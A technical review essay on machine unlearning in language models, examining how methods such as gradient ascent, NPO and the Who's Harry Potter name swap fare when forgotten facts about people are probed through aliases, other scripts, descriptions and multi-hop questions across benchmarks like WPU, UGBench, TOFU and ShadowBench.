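In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) considered making a model forget the Harry Potter books by penalising it for predicting their text, but decided against it. Many of the words a model predicts in a novel aren't specific to that novel. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalising the next word mostly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". If the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" initially makes "Hermione" the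 most likely word.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = E_F[log p(y | x)] − E_R[log p(y | x)]

A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty on any change in the model's predictions for the retain set. Either version protects what the model knows about Garrincha if the retain set has questions about him. Both versions may also narrow what the model unlearns. When the forget set asks where Pelé was born and the retain set asks the same about other footballers, the most obvious difference is the token "Pelé". The easiest solution is to change how the model handles that token, which has little effect on its answer to a question that contains only "Edson".

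Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits how far the training goes. Its loss compares the current model's probability for the answer, p, with the original model's, p₀:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_F[log σ(−β log(p/p₀))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Writing s = (p/p₀)^β turns the loss into (2/β) E_F[log(1 + s)], and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2s/(1 + s). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, set β to 0.1, which makes the brake gentle. When the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was, the factor is still about 0.67. The factor depends only on the prompts in the forget set. Once the answer under "Pelé" is improbable enough, the updates shrink, however probable the answer under "Edson" still is.

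An engineer can also train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions in the forget set. The model could learn to refuse any question that contains "Pelé", or any question about the man himself. Both rules fit the training data equally well, but only the second covers questions that use his birth name. A broader rule, such as refusing questions about anyone unfamiliar, might cover them by accident.

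A model can also learn to refuse a question without losing the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model the whole set, then make it forget part of it. After refusal training plus retain-set training, Llama 2 7B's replies overlapped with the correct answers slightly less than those of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors (36.6 against 39.6 on a scale of 0 to 100). But the refusal-trained model still gave the correct answers an average length-adjusted probability of 87 per cent, against 15 per cent for the other model.

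### Swapping the name

Eldan and Russinovich combined two methods to estimate, for every token in the books, what a model that had never read them would predict next. They then trained Llama 2 7B to make those predictions instead.

Eldan and Russinovich used a list of about 1,500 anchored terms, which are expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books. To make it, they gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it for these expressions, each with a generic substitute. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted at each point. After "Harry Potter studies", the model tends to predict "magic", but after an ordinary name it tends to predict an ordinary subject. They then trained the model on the original text, with "Harry" still in it, to make the predictions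 it had made for the substituted text.

They point out that giving "Harry" the embedding of "Jon" would not be enough, because a user could swap the names in the prompt and swap them back in the reply. They wanted to break the link between the character and his world.

The other way uses a reinforced model, a copy trained further on the books. Words whose scores rise after this extra training are probably specific to the books, so the method lowers them:

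v_generic = v_base − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_base)

Each v is a list of scores for the possible next tokens. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "Tom" at 7, and the reinforced model scores them at 13 and 7. With α = 2, "Ron" drops to 4 while "Tom" stays at 7 and becomes the prediction. The reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, so the method also gives generic targets to passages that use a pronoun or a nickname instead of a name.

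After about one GPU-hour of training, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22 per cent to zero, and scores on seven general benchmarks had fallen by at most 2.3 percentage points. The method treats an alias like the main name if the list includes it. If the books use an alias that the list leaves out, such as "the Boy Who Lived", it stays in the substituted text, where it can identify the character and lead the model to predict the facts it should forget. The method does not train on aliases that never occur in the books.

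Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, adapted the name swap to real people. To make a model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they ran it on his Wikipedia page with his name replaced by each of 20 little-known or invented names, such as "Paul Marston", and averaged the predictions. They also told the model to write about the replacement person, so that it would not draw on what it knew about Wattenbach. Before training, they moved the probability of each replacement name back to the original name, using software that finds every mention of a person in a text. Without this step, the model tended to switch to a different person. The training therefore covers every way the page refers to Wattenbach, including any alias.

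### Little-known people under a second name

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), and used it for the most favourable direct test of aliases. It covers 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month and about whom Llama 2 7B could answer at least four questions correctly before unlearning. The forget set for each person is their Wikipedia page, which averages about 1,100 tokens.

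GPT-4 suggested aliases and the researchers checked them by hand, which left nine people with a usable one. José Batlle y Ordóñez, a president of Uruguay, became Pepe Batlle. The researchers put the aliases into the test questions and scored the replies for unlearning efficacy, which combines low overlap with the correct answer and GPT-4's rating of how well the reply withheld the facts. Higher scores mean more forgetting:

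| Method | Original name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with retain-set training | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| NPO, with retain-set training | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Training to refuse | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Lowering the score of each original token | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* name swap | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, one replacement name | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 replacement names | 84.1 | 88.9 |

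No method lost more than 2.8 points under the alias, and Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to a change of name. But the sample is very small, since nine people would give about 43 questions at the benchmark's average of just under five per person. Some of the aliases also appear occasionally in the Wikipedia pages, so the methods had trained on them directly.

The table has no score for the untouched model under the aliases. WPU includes only questions that Llama 2 answered correctly under the full name, and the researchers did not repeat this check for the aliases. The original name swap scores 14 points higher under the alias than under the name it trained on. Unlearning is unlikely to work so much better on a name it barely touched, so Llama 2 more likely already knew less under the name Pepe Batlle than under José Batlle y Ordóñez. In the pilot by Nishida and colleagues,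 Pythia-12B failed under the alias on 40 per cent of the pairs it got right under the canonical name. If Llama 2 is similar, much of the apparent forgetting in the alias column involves facts it could not recall under the alias even before unlearning. GPT-4 also gave a reply with invented facts the top rating for privacy, so an untouched model that confused Pepe Batlle with somebody else would have scored well.

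### Replaced names in UGBench

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their benchmark, UGBench. They define the unlearning scope as everything a model should forget along with the trained question. A model meant to forget that Prince Charles's son is Prince William should also fail to answer when asked for the son of "Charles Philip Arthur George" (subject replacement), William's father (reversed relation) or the birthday of Charles's son (one-hop reasoning). In the first version of the benchmark, they tested 13 methods: gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain-set training, plus four others. The version they published at a conference in July 2026 tests 15.

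The subject-replacement part has 293 questions, 73 to forget and 220 to retain. The test Yao and colleagues used for knowledge editing also has 293 questions, and both draw on zsRE, so the questions are probably the same. After unlearning with nearly every method, the models still scored very high on questions with replaced names. The exception changes no weights and only adds an instruction to the prompt, telling the model to act as if it had never known the subject.

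As with an edited fact stated in the prompt, the model can link the two names in its context, but the old fact stays in the weights. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a similar instruction scored 82.9 for unlearning on ordinary questions, but 5.0 when they put up to 100 example answers about other people before the question.

For the other methods, it is less clear that the replaced names were the problem. The scores for the replaced names have no counterpart for the original questions, so a method might have failed on the aliases because it never removed the fact at all. UGBench's results on TOFU make this plausible. They give the probability of the right answer, adjusted for length, after Llama 2 7B unlearned 10 of the 200 invented authors:

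| Method | Trained questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the 10 authors | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| Gradient difference | 85.1 | 59.6 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| Training to refuse | 92.2 | 69.3 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* subtraction | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| PerMU (Wang and colleagues) | 39.2 | 30.1 |

In this table, the older methods hardly erased even the exact wording of the forget set, though Wang and colleagues describe existing methods as erasing only that wording. The answers were less probable on the rephrased questions than on the trained ones, perhaps because the model had learned them less firmly in that form.

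Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the zsRE questions so that they would know the answers. If that training included the replaced names, the models learned the answer separately under each name, and removing it by unlearning under only one name would have been harder than in an ordinary model.

Wang and colleagues also examined a model's hidden states after gradient ascent. They converted the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, much as Geva and colleagues did, and followed the first token of the correct answer. Its rank rose rapidly in the middle layers and stayed high to the end. They concluded that gradient ascent leaves the fact in the middle layers. This fits the account in which those layers add stored information about a person, and it is a reason to expect the fact to leak under an alias that reaches the same layers. However, because the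 answer still ranked high in the last layers, the result is another sign that the training was too weak, not clear evidence that the fact survives only inside the network.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PerMU, adds random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, as in the corrupted run of causal tracing. The model then fails to recall the person and relies on grammar and context. PerMU multiplies the normal predictions by a strength setting, C, subtracts them from the noisy predictions, and trains the model to give the result when it reads the question without noise. Wang and colleagues chose the name's tokens because the model's output was roughly twice as sensitive to changes there as elsewhere. On the trained questions in the table, PerMU closed about two thirds of the gap between its strongest rival (task vectors, at 78.7) and the model that never saw the authors. But the noise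 and the training prompts both use the name in the forget set, so nothing in the method specifically targets an alias. The 2026 version reports an improvement of up to 40.7 per cent in forgetting what it calls implicit knowledge, which covers replaced names together with the other three kinds of question.

### Famous musicians under their nicknames

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, whose alias prompts go beyond the canonical name, supplies the baseline missing from WPU. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on 11 very famous music acts, including Beyoncé, Eminem and Queen, and includes the untouched model. The figures are the percentage of prompts that still recovered information about the target:

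| Model | Direct questions | Alias only | Simple questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 77 | 89 | 84 |
| OPT-OUT | 73 | 74 | 71 |
| SimNPO | 85 | 88 | 94 |
| ReGLU | 55 | 94 | 85 |
| LUNAR | 79 | 70 | 80 |
| ERUF | 13 | 22 | 33 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* proposes ERUF, which finds directions in the feed-forward layers that distinguish one person from others and trains the model to dampen those directions.

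SimNPO, OPT-OUT and LUNAR had little effect even on direct questions, so their alias scores show only that a fact that was never removed is still available. ReGLU lowered recovery on direct questions by 22 points, and in a separate check only 1.5 per cent of the ReGLU model's replies contained the target's name. But recovery through aliases was slightly higher than in the untouched model. ReGLU also damaged the model's handling of ordinary text, raising perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 51 per cent. A method can therefore harm a model in general and still leave the fact recoverable through aliases.

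ERUF's effect carried over to aliases much better, though recovery was still somewhat higher through aliases than through direct questions. Its developers also designed the test, and they did not tune the rival methods for alias prompts. ERUF's training also penalises the tokens of the person's name, and it suppressed knowledge of some related musicians who were not targets.

### Which name to unlearn

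The name used to unlearn a person can matter more than the name used to test the model afterward. *Less is More* (2026) introduces Geometric Unlearning, which needs no documents about the target and generates its own training prompts from an anchor, normally the target's name. When the anchor was the proper name, the model forgot roughly as much under alias prompts as under the original ones. When the anchor was an alias or a misspelled name, it forgot much less. On two measures of what the model could still reproduce, where lower is better, the scores were 0.172 and 0.060 with the proper name and 0.315 and 0.352 with the misspelling. General ability was almost the same in both cases.

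One reason may be that a model prompted with a poor anchor produces text mostly unrelated to the target, so the training affects the wrong material. The experiments appear to use TOFU's settings, which would make the good result under aliases less impressive. An invented author has no aliases in ordinary text, so the model could connect a second name to the author only through shared words or spelling, and failing to answer under that name would count as forgetting.

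### Names in other languages and scripts

"Пеле", the Cyrillic spelling of Pelé, is also an alias. But researchers who test unlearning across languages usually translate the whole question, so the rest of the wording changes too, and the name may not change at all. Liu and colleagues translated their WPU questions into Spanish and French, where most names in Latin letters stay the same. No method lost more than 7.2 points of unlearning efficacy, and several gained.

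Tests with more distant languages found larger gaps. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning in one of them, the model forgot as fully in fewer than 20 per cent of the others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested ten languages and found that unlearning lowered the model's recall less in other languages than in the trained one. On TOFU, *OFMU* (2025) reports that NPO and SimNPO did worse when the question was in a second language and the answer had to be in English.

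Script seems to matter separately from language family. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning in English carried over better to Russian, a related language in another script, than to Chinese, which shares neither family nor script with English. Unlearning in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters, could carry over to English and German better than to Chinese. Shared letters probably mean shared tokens, and this may matter more for names than for sentences, since "Pelé" is spelled the same in Turkish and English.

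Unlearning in languages with a lot of training text, such as English, also carried over to other languages more strongly than unlearning in languages with less. Together with the results for anchors, this suggests that an engineer who can unlearn under only one name should choose the one the model knows best, which is not always the canonical name.

The closest thing to an alias test in this work keeps the language and changes only the script. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does this for Hindi and Chinese. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which also tests Hindi in Latin letters, finds that forgetting often carries over between closely related forms but can weaken greatly across languages and scripts. These tests change the script of the whole question, so a sharper test would change only the name, for example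 by asking in English about "Пеле" (Pelé).

### Why the results disagree

WPU and UGBench disagree partly because they use different forget sets. A Wikipedia page mentions a person dozens of times, often by surname or pronoun and sometimes by nickname, and the WPU methods train on the whole page. Each zsRE question uses one fixed name. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* cites earlier work in which the coverage of the forget set strongly affected how well a model forgot an entity, as the gradient formula would suggest. Each additional way the forget set refers to Pelé is another x, and at least one is likely to have a gradient similar to the alias's.

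The two benchmarks test different halves of the *Who's Harry Potter* method under the same name. Liu and colleagues implemented the name swap and left out the reinforced model, while Wang and colleagues subtracted the reinforced model's predictions and did not swap names. The good alias score in one benchmark and the poor ones in the other are therefore weak evidence about the original method, which combines both halves.

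Shared tokens also help in some tests. "Pepe Batlle" keeps a surname from "José Batlle y Ordóñez". "Ping pang" and "table tennis", a pair from the editing version of the zsRE test, have no word in common. "Charles Philip Arthur George" contains "Charles" but ends in a different word, and models seem to gather most of their information about a person at the last token of the name. None of the tests separates aliases that share words with the original name from those that don't, so the size of this effect is unknown.

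The tests also cover different kinds of people. WPU deliberately leaves out celebrities, because knowledge of them is spread over so many documents that removing it would damage the model. The ERUF test uses musicians of the kind WPU leaves out. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared four unlearning methods on two models in *The Silence of the Facts*. They found that popular entities were harder to remove from the larger models, often with a loss of related knowledge, while rare facts were much easier to remove. Fame probably affects aliases too, because a star's nickname appears in thousands of articles alongside the facts, so the model can learn those facts under the nickname directly. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 did better on the alias prompts than on the direct ones. For a minor historian, the model may have learned little under the second name.

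The strength of the unlearning also varied between studies. Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate until all the methods preserved a similar amount of general ability, which kept the models functional but left most of the target knowledge in place. Liu and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each method, and some of their models were damaged. After gradient ascent, their model answered a question about the humanist Benedetto Varchi with a string of repeated letters, so its score of 89.7 under aliases is meaningless. The model they trained to refuse also refused unrelated questions. In *ShadowBench* (2026), Llama 3 8B likewise forgot only with severe damage to its general ability.

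Finally, some of the disagreement comes from scoring. ROUGE-L, the usual measure of text overlap, takes the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the reference answer, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Pelé was born in Três Corações, Brazil", the wrong reply "Pelé was born in Lisbon, Portugal" shares four of seven words and scores 0.57, while the correct reply "The city of Três Corações" scores 0.29. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) documents both kinds of error in real outputs. Aliases add another bias. A reply that repeats the name in the question ("Edson was born in…") doesn't match "Pelé" in the reference, so its score falls even if the model has forgotten nothing.

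Using a second model as a judge can avoid this. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), the judge accepts any reply that clearly refers to the right thing, whatever name it uses, so "STS-107" counts as correct where the reference has "28th flight". Such a judge finds knowledge that word overlap misses, so unlearning methods will look worse under it.

The alias results above are all averages, which can also hide leaks. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a question as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of it, and by that standard the usual tests underestimated the remaining knowledge by up to 43 per cent. If a person has ten aliases and each has a 10 per cent chance of bringing out a fact, the average is only 10 per cent, but the probability that at least one alias works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, if the chances are independent.

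## Reaching an unlearned person without using a name

Every question in the alias tests used some name for the person. A question can also identify Pelé by a description, such as "the only player to win three men's World Cups", or through a chain of facts that starts with another person or thing. A forget set made of questions about "Pelé" contains neither kind of wording.

### From a description to a person

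To immediately answer "In which country was the only player to win three men's World Cups born?", a model has to identify Pelé from the description and then recall that he was born in Brazil. When a prompt contains his name, the early layers identify him and the layers above add what the model knows about him. When it contains only the description, the model probably identifies him in a later layer, which leaves fewer layers for recalling where he was born.

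Models often fail to combine two facts that they know separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of this failure. Sometimes the lower layers retrieved the right intermediate entity but the higher layers did not use it. A control model that has not undergone unlearning is therefore even more important here than in the alias tests.

A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by first writing that the player is Pelé and then continuing as if the question had named him. This may not be enough after unlearning. The forget set used that name, so the model might identify Pelé and still be unable to say where he was born.

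Chains also differ in where the unlearned person appears. Stephen King is the answer to "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?", while Elon Musk is an intermediate step in "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, separately tests whether a model can get from a person to an attribute and from an attribute or record to the person. Most forget sets target only the step from person to attribute. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store a fact and its reverse separately, so the step from attribute to person could survive unlearning.

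### Questions built from the model's own answers

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, built their test from Llama 3.1 8B's answers before unlearning. They prompted the model about a person, broke its replies into fact triples, and then prompted it about the new entities in those triples. Repeating this gave a network of linked facts, with about 140 entities per person at a depth of three steps. They merged two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", if the model's answers confirmed that both referred to the same person.

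They then wrote questions that reached the unlearned person through one, two or three links. A one-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*, a two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and a three-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is the Overlook Hotel's winter caretaker. The researchers kept only questions that the original model could answer, though its score of 84.1 per cent on three-hop questions suggests that this filter was not strict.

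They tested 12 unlearning methods on famous people. Nine were gradient ascent, training to refuse, and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of protection for other knowledge. The others were an instruction in the prompt, task vectors (which subtract the weight changes that come from training on the forget set), and ULD, which subtracts the scores of an assistant model trained on the forget set. The figures are percentages of correct answers, so lower means more forgetting:

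| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

With every method, the model answered more questions correctly as the chain grew longer. The untouched model did worse on longer chains, so the raw averages understate the trend. After unlearning, the model could still answer about 20 per cent of what the untouched model could at one hop, 28 per cent at two and 40 per cent at three. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, and with TOFU's invented authors. But each run unlearned only 1 per cent of the targets, or two of the 200 famous people, and each score averages three runs.

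When the researchers also put aliases into the two-hop questions, average accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.4 per cent, with an increase for all 12 methods. The untouched model's accuracy hardly changed (97.2 to 97.4). The aliases were for intermediate entities in the chain, such as a book or a character, and not for the unlearned person, so the result is no evidence about whether a model can still recall facts under "Stephen Edwin King" after a method has unlearned "Stephen King". One possible reason for the rise is that texts about King mention his books by their usual titles, so unlearning weakens what the model knows under those titles more than what it knows under the alternatives.

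Some of the correct answers to two-hop questions probably didn't involve two steps. Unlearning also damaged facts one step away from the target, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is. Average accuracy on these fell from 98.9 to 61.7 per cent. If models had to combine a neighbouring fact with the unlearned one, and the two survived independently, they would get about 0.617 × 0.201, or 12 per cent, of two-hop questions right. They got 27 per cent right. The estimate is rough because the averages come from different questions, but it suggests that models often used a more direct link. Reviews and fan pages mention Jack Torrance and Stephen King together, so a model could connect the two names without going through the book. It would then need only one hop, starting from a name that the forget set never covered.

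Shah and colleagues have a different explanation, based on the layers at which the model identifies each entity. They took the hidden states from one layer at a time and inserted them in place of X in the prompt "cat is cat, table is table, blue is blue, X is", so that the model would say what each state represented. For the direct question about *The Shining*, the model could identify Stephen King from the middle layers. For the Jack Torrance question, *The Shining* appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the model could almost never identify King for the direct question, but it still identified him in the later layers for the Jack Torrance question. The researchers suggest that unlearning disrupts the middle layers that direct questions rely on but misses the later ones.

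This would fit the editing results, where changes made with AlphaEdit mostly failed if the model had to work out the subject from an earlier fact. But Shah and colleagues analyzed only one example, which they chose because unlearning had worked on the direct question and failed on the chained one, and they call the analysis qualitative. Layers 12 to 32 also include most of the middle of a 32-layer network, so the two routes are less separate than the explanation implies.

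### Removing one link from a chain

A chain can also pass through a fact that the model has unlearned. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, unlearned individual facts and then asked questions of two to four hops that depended on them. The questions came from MQuAKE, a dataset made for knowledge editing, and most relied on just one unlearned fact. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after it unlearned 5 per cent of the facts, as percentages of questions for which the correct answer was the model's top prediction:

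| Model | Unlearned facts, asked directly | Chains that use them | Other facts, asked directly | Other chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| NPO | 11.0 | 21.8 | 14.1 | 22.1 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |

NPO alone damaged the model so much that it did as badly on the facts it was supposed to keep as on the ones it was supposed to forget. With retain-set training added, accuracy fell by 32 points on the unlearned facts but by only 8 on the chains that use them. Accuracy on chains with no unlearned fact fell by 3 points, so at most about 5 of the 8 points came from losing a fact in the chain. In the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on the affected chains rose from 81.4 to 88.5 per cent, probably because the retain-set training gave it practice with this kind of question.

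Ranking the correct answer first is easier than writing it. On the affected chains, the overlap between Llama's written answers and the correct ones was only 29.2 out of 100 before unlearning, and 29.1 after NPO with retain-set training. Llama may therefore have been much worse at these chains before unlearning than the 98.1 per cent figure suggests.

The model could also reach a right answer through a wrong intermediate step. Asked which continent contains the home country of the rugby team Castres Olympique, the untouched Llama placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France and still answered "Europe". There are so few continents that a model can lose the intermediate fact and still answer correctly. After gradient ascent with retain-set training, however, the model wrote out both steps correctly, including the one the method had been used to unlearn.

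Choi and colleagues propose a filter called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits a chain into direct questions, and the original model answers each one. If the unlearned model gives any of these answers a low enough probability, the system refuses to reply. On a model unlearned with NPO and retain-set training, the filter cut accuracy on the affected chains from 90.0 to 7.4 per cent, and on the other chains from 95.4 to 86.2. The unlearned model could evidently recognise the forbidden facts once GPT-4o had split the chain into direct questions. But the filter needs a copy of the original model with every fact intact, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't erase the knowledge from the weights.

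Longer chains don't always leak more. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They scored forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before, so 100 per cent means complete forgetting. In 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method, the score was higher on chains than on direct questions. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 82.8 per cent on chains and 72.0 per cent on direct questions.

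Whether a question includes the person's name may partly explain the difference from Shah and colleagues' results. One of Qian and colleagues' chains asks in which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. The question omits France, the intermediate answer, but names the person whose citizenship the model unlearned. A method that mainly changes how the model handles that name could still block the chain. The question about Jack Torrance contains no name for Stephen King, so such a method would have little effect on it.

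Qian and colleagues also asked about unlearned facts using an alias of the subject. The models forgot less under the alias than on direct questions in 11 of the 18 combinations. On Llama 3.1 8B, forgetting fell from 59.0 to 39.8 per cent with task vectors. With RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for the forget set, it rose from 22.0 to 81.6 per cent. RMU is probably damaging something besides the targeted fact, since forgetting was so much higher under a name it didn't target. With some methods, forgetting was lower still on questions that ask the model to eliminate alternatives. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 71.9 per cent on direct questions and 31.4 per cent on these, although ruling out alternatives may also make the answer easier to guess.

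### Descriptions of famous people

The chains in these tests mostly use the name of something else, such as a book, a company or a team. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* comes closer to a pure description. Its test on famous musicians also includes prompts that only describe the target and prompts that only give a clue about a relationship. The figures are the percentages of prompts that recovered information about the target:

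| Model | Description only | Relationship clue |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70 | 79 |
| OPT-OUT | 53 | 55 |
| SimNPO | 86 | 91 |
| ReGLU | 82 | 73 |
| LUNAR | 71 | 69 |
| ERUF | 21 | 16 |

SimNPO again had no useful effect. ReGLU lowered recovery on direct questions but raised it by 12 points on descriptions. OPT-OUT lowered recovery by only 4 points on direct questions but by 17 on descriptions, so removing the name from a question doesn't always make unlearning less effective. ERUF did best on both kinds of prompt, as it had with aliases.

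### Matching two facts about an unnamed person

*ShadowBench* removes the person's name from both the question and the answer. The question gives one fact about someone, with the name and pronouns replaced by "the subject", and the model has to choose which of four other facts is about the same person. For example, if the given fact is that the subject founded the space company Blue Origin, the right option is that the subject founded Amazon. Most models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

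The facts come from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia and cover technology figures, tennis players and actors. In each field, the researchers compared the most popular 10 per cent of people with the least popular 10 per cent whose articles were long enough. They revised the test twice because models used shortcuts to rule out options, relying on pronouns and dates in the first version and on terms such as "Best Actress" in the second. The final version draws the wrong options from people of the same gender, popularity group and generation.

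As a control, the researchers put the name back into the question. This table gives the percentage of correct answers with the name, followed by the percentage without it:

| People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 74.5 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| Technology, obscure | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 76.6 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Tennis, famous | 58.0 → 47.8 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 93.4 → 88.1 |
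| Tennis, obscure | 56.6 → 53.6 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 79.1 |
| Actors, famous | 54.1 → 44.0 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Actors, obscure | 40.3 → 41.0 | 77.6 → 56.9 | 78.4 → 61.7 |

For famous people, the two commercial models lost at most 6 points without the name, so they could usually work out who the question meant. The only loss above 20 points was GPT-5.4's on obscure actors, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17. The researchers conclude that models depend on names to retrieve facts, but the nameless question also requires an extra step, so some loss would be expected even if the model stored each fact independently of any name. For unlearning, the small losses matter more, because they show that a description of a famous person works almost as well as the name.

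The researchers then made two smaller models unlearn Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers that all contained his name. They tested only nameless questions that the untouched model had answered correctly after explicitly identifying him. Besides accuracy, they measured the Latent Entity Leakage Rate, which is the share of questions for which the model's written reasoning contains the unlearned person's name:

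| Model and method | Nameless questions about Musk | Musk's name in the reasoning | Nameless questions about similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (either model) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
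| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

After NPO, Qwen still correctly answered 64.9 per cent of the questions about Musk that did not name him, and it wrote his name in 92.2 per cent of its reasoning traces. The researchers call this an "illusion of forgetting". The supposedly unlearned knowledge did leak, but several features of the experiment affect how to interpret the figures.

The baselines are 100 per cent because the researchers kept only questions that the untouched model had answered correctly. Untouched Qwen got only 62 per cent of the nameless questions about famous technology figures right, and some of those answers were probably lucky. Some of the lucky answers would be wrong on a second attempt even without unlearning. Requiring the model to have named Musk removes some of this luck, but not all of it. The drop from 100 to 64.9 per cent therefore probably overstates the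 effect of unlearning.

After NPO, Qwen also got worse at questions about similar people. Its accuracy on these was 75.8 per cent, only 11 points higher than on the questions about Musk. The Qwen percentages are all consistent with sets of 77 questions about Musk and 95 about the others, and a gap of 11 points between sets that small could be due to chance. These results strengthen the case that NPO did little to remove what the model knew about Musk in particular.

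Forgetting on direct questions was also less clear than the researchers suggest. Gradient ascent and gradient difference made the exact answers much less probable, but overlap with the correct answers barely fell, from 0.311 to 0.272 and 0.282 respectively. It is therefore unsurprising that these two models leaked. NPO reduced the overlap to 0.112, but it also reduced overlap on the retain set by nearly the same proportion, from 0.272 to 0.102, so some of its apparent success on direct questions was general damage to the model's writing.

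Musk's name almost disappeared from Llama's reasoning after gradient ascent and gradient difference. But accuracy on similar people also fell to about half, and to 36.5 per cent after NPO, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Llama had lost much of its ability to do the task for anyone, so it had not forgotten Musk in any useful sense.

The task may also require recall in a direction that unlearning never targeted. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must identify the person the question describes, then the person each option describes, and pick the match. Both identifications go from facts to a person, whereas unlearning on the forget set trained the model not to go from Musk's name to facts about him. If models store the two directions separately, as the reversal experiments suggest, Qwen could have lost many answers to direct questions about Musk and still recognised him from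 descriptions of his companies.

### Whether the model needs the name

To test whether Qwen was using the names it wrote, the researchers took 50 questions it had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 per cent. They conclude that writing the name helps the model connect the two facts. This is plausible, since a question that names a person is much easier than one that only describes them.

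However, the 100 per cent is again the result of selection, and having to avoid any word could disrupt reasoning. Telling the model to avoid an unrelated word would have been a useful control. Accuracy was also still 63 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model could often match the facts without writing the name.

Repeating the NPO experiment on other people in Qwen showed a sharp difference between famous and obscure targets:

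| People unlearned | Nameless accuracy, famous | Name in reasoning, famous | Nameless accuracy, obscure | Name in reasoning, obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Tennis | 79.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Actors | 36.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 | 0 |

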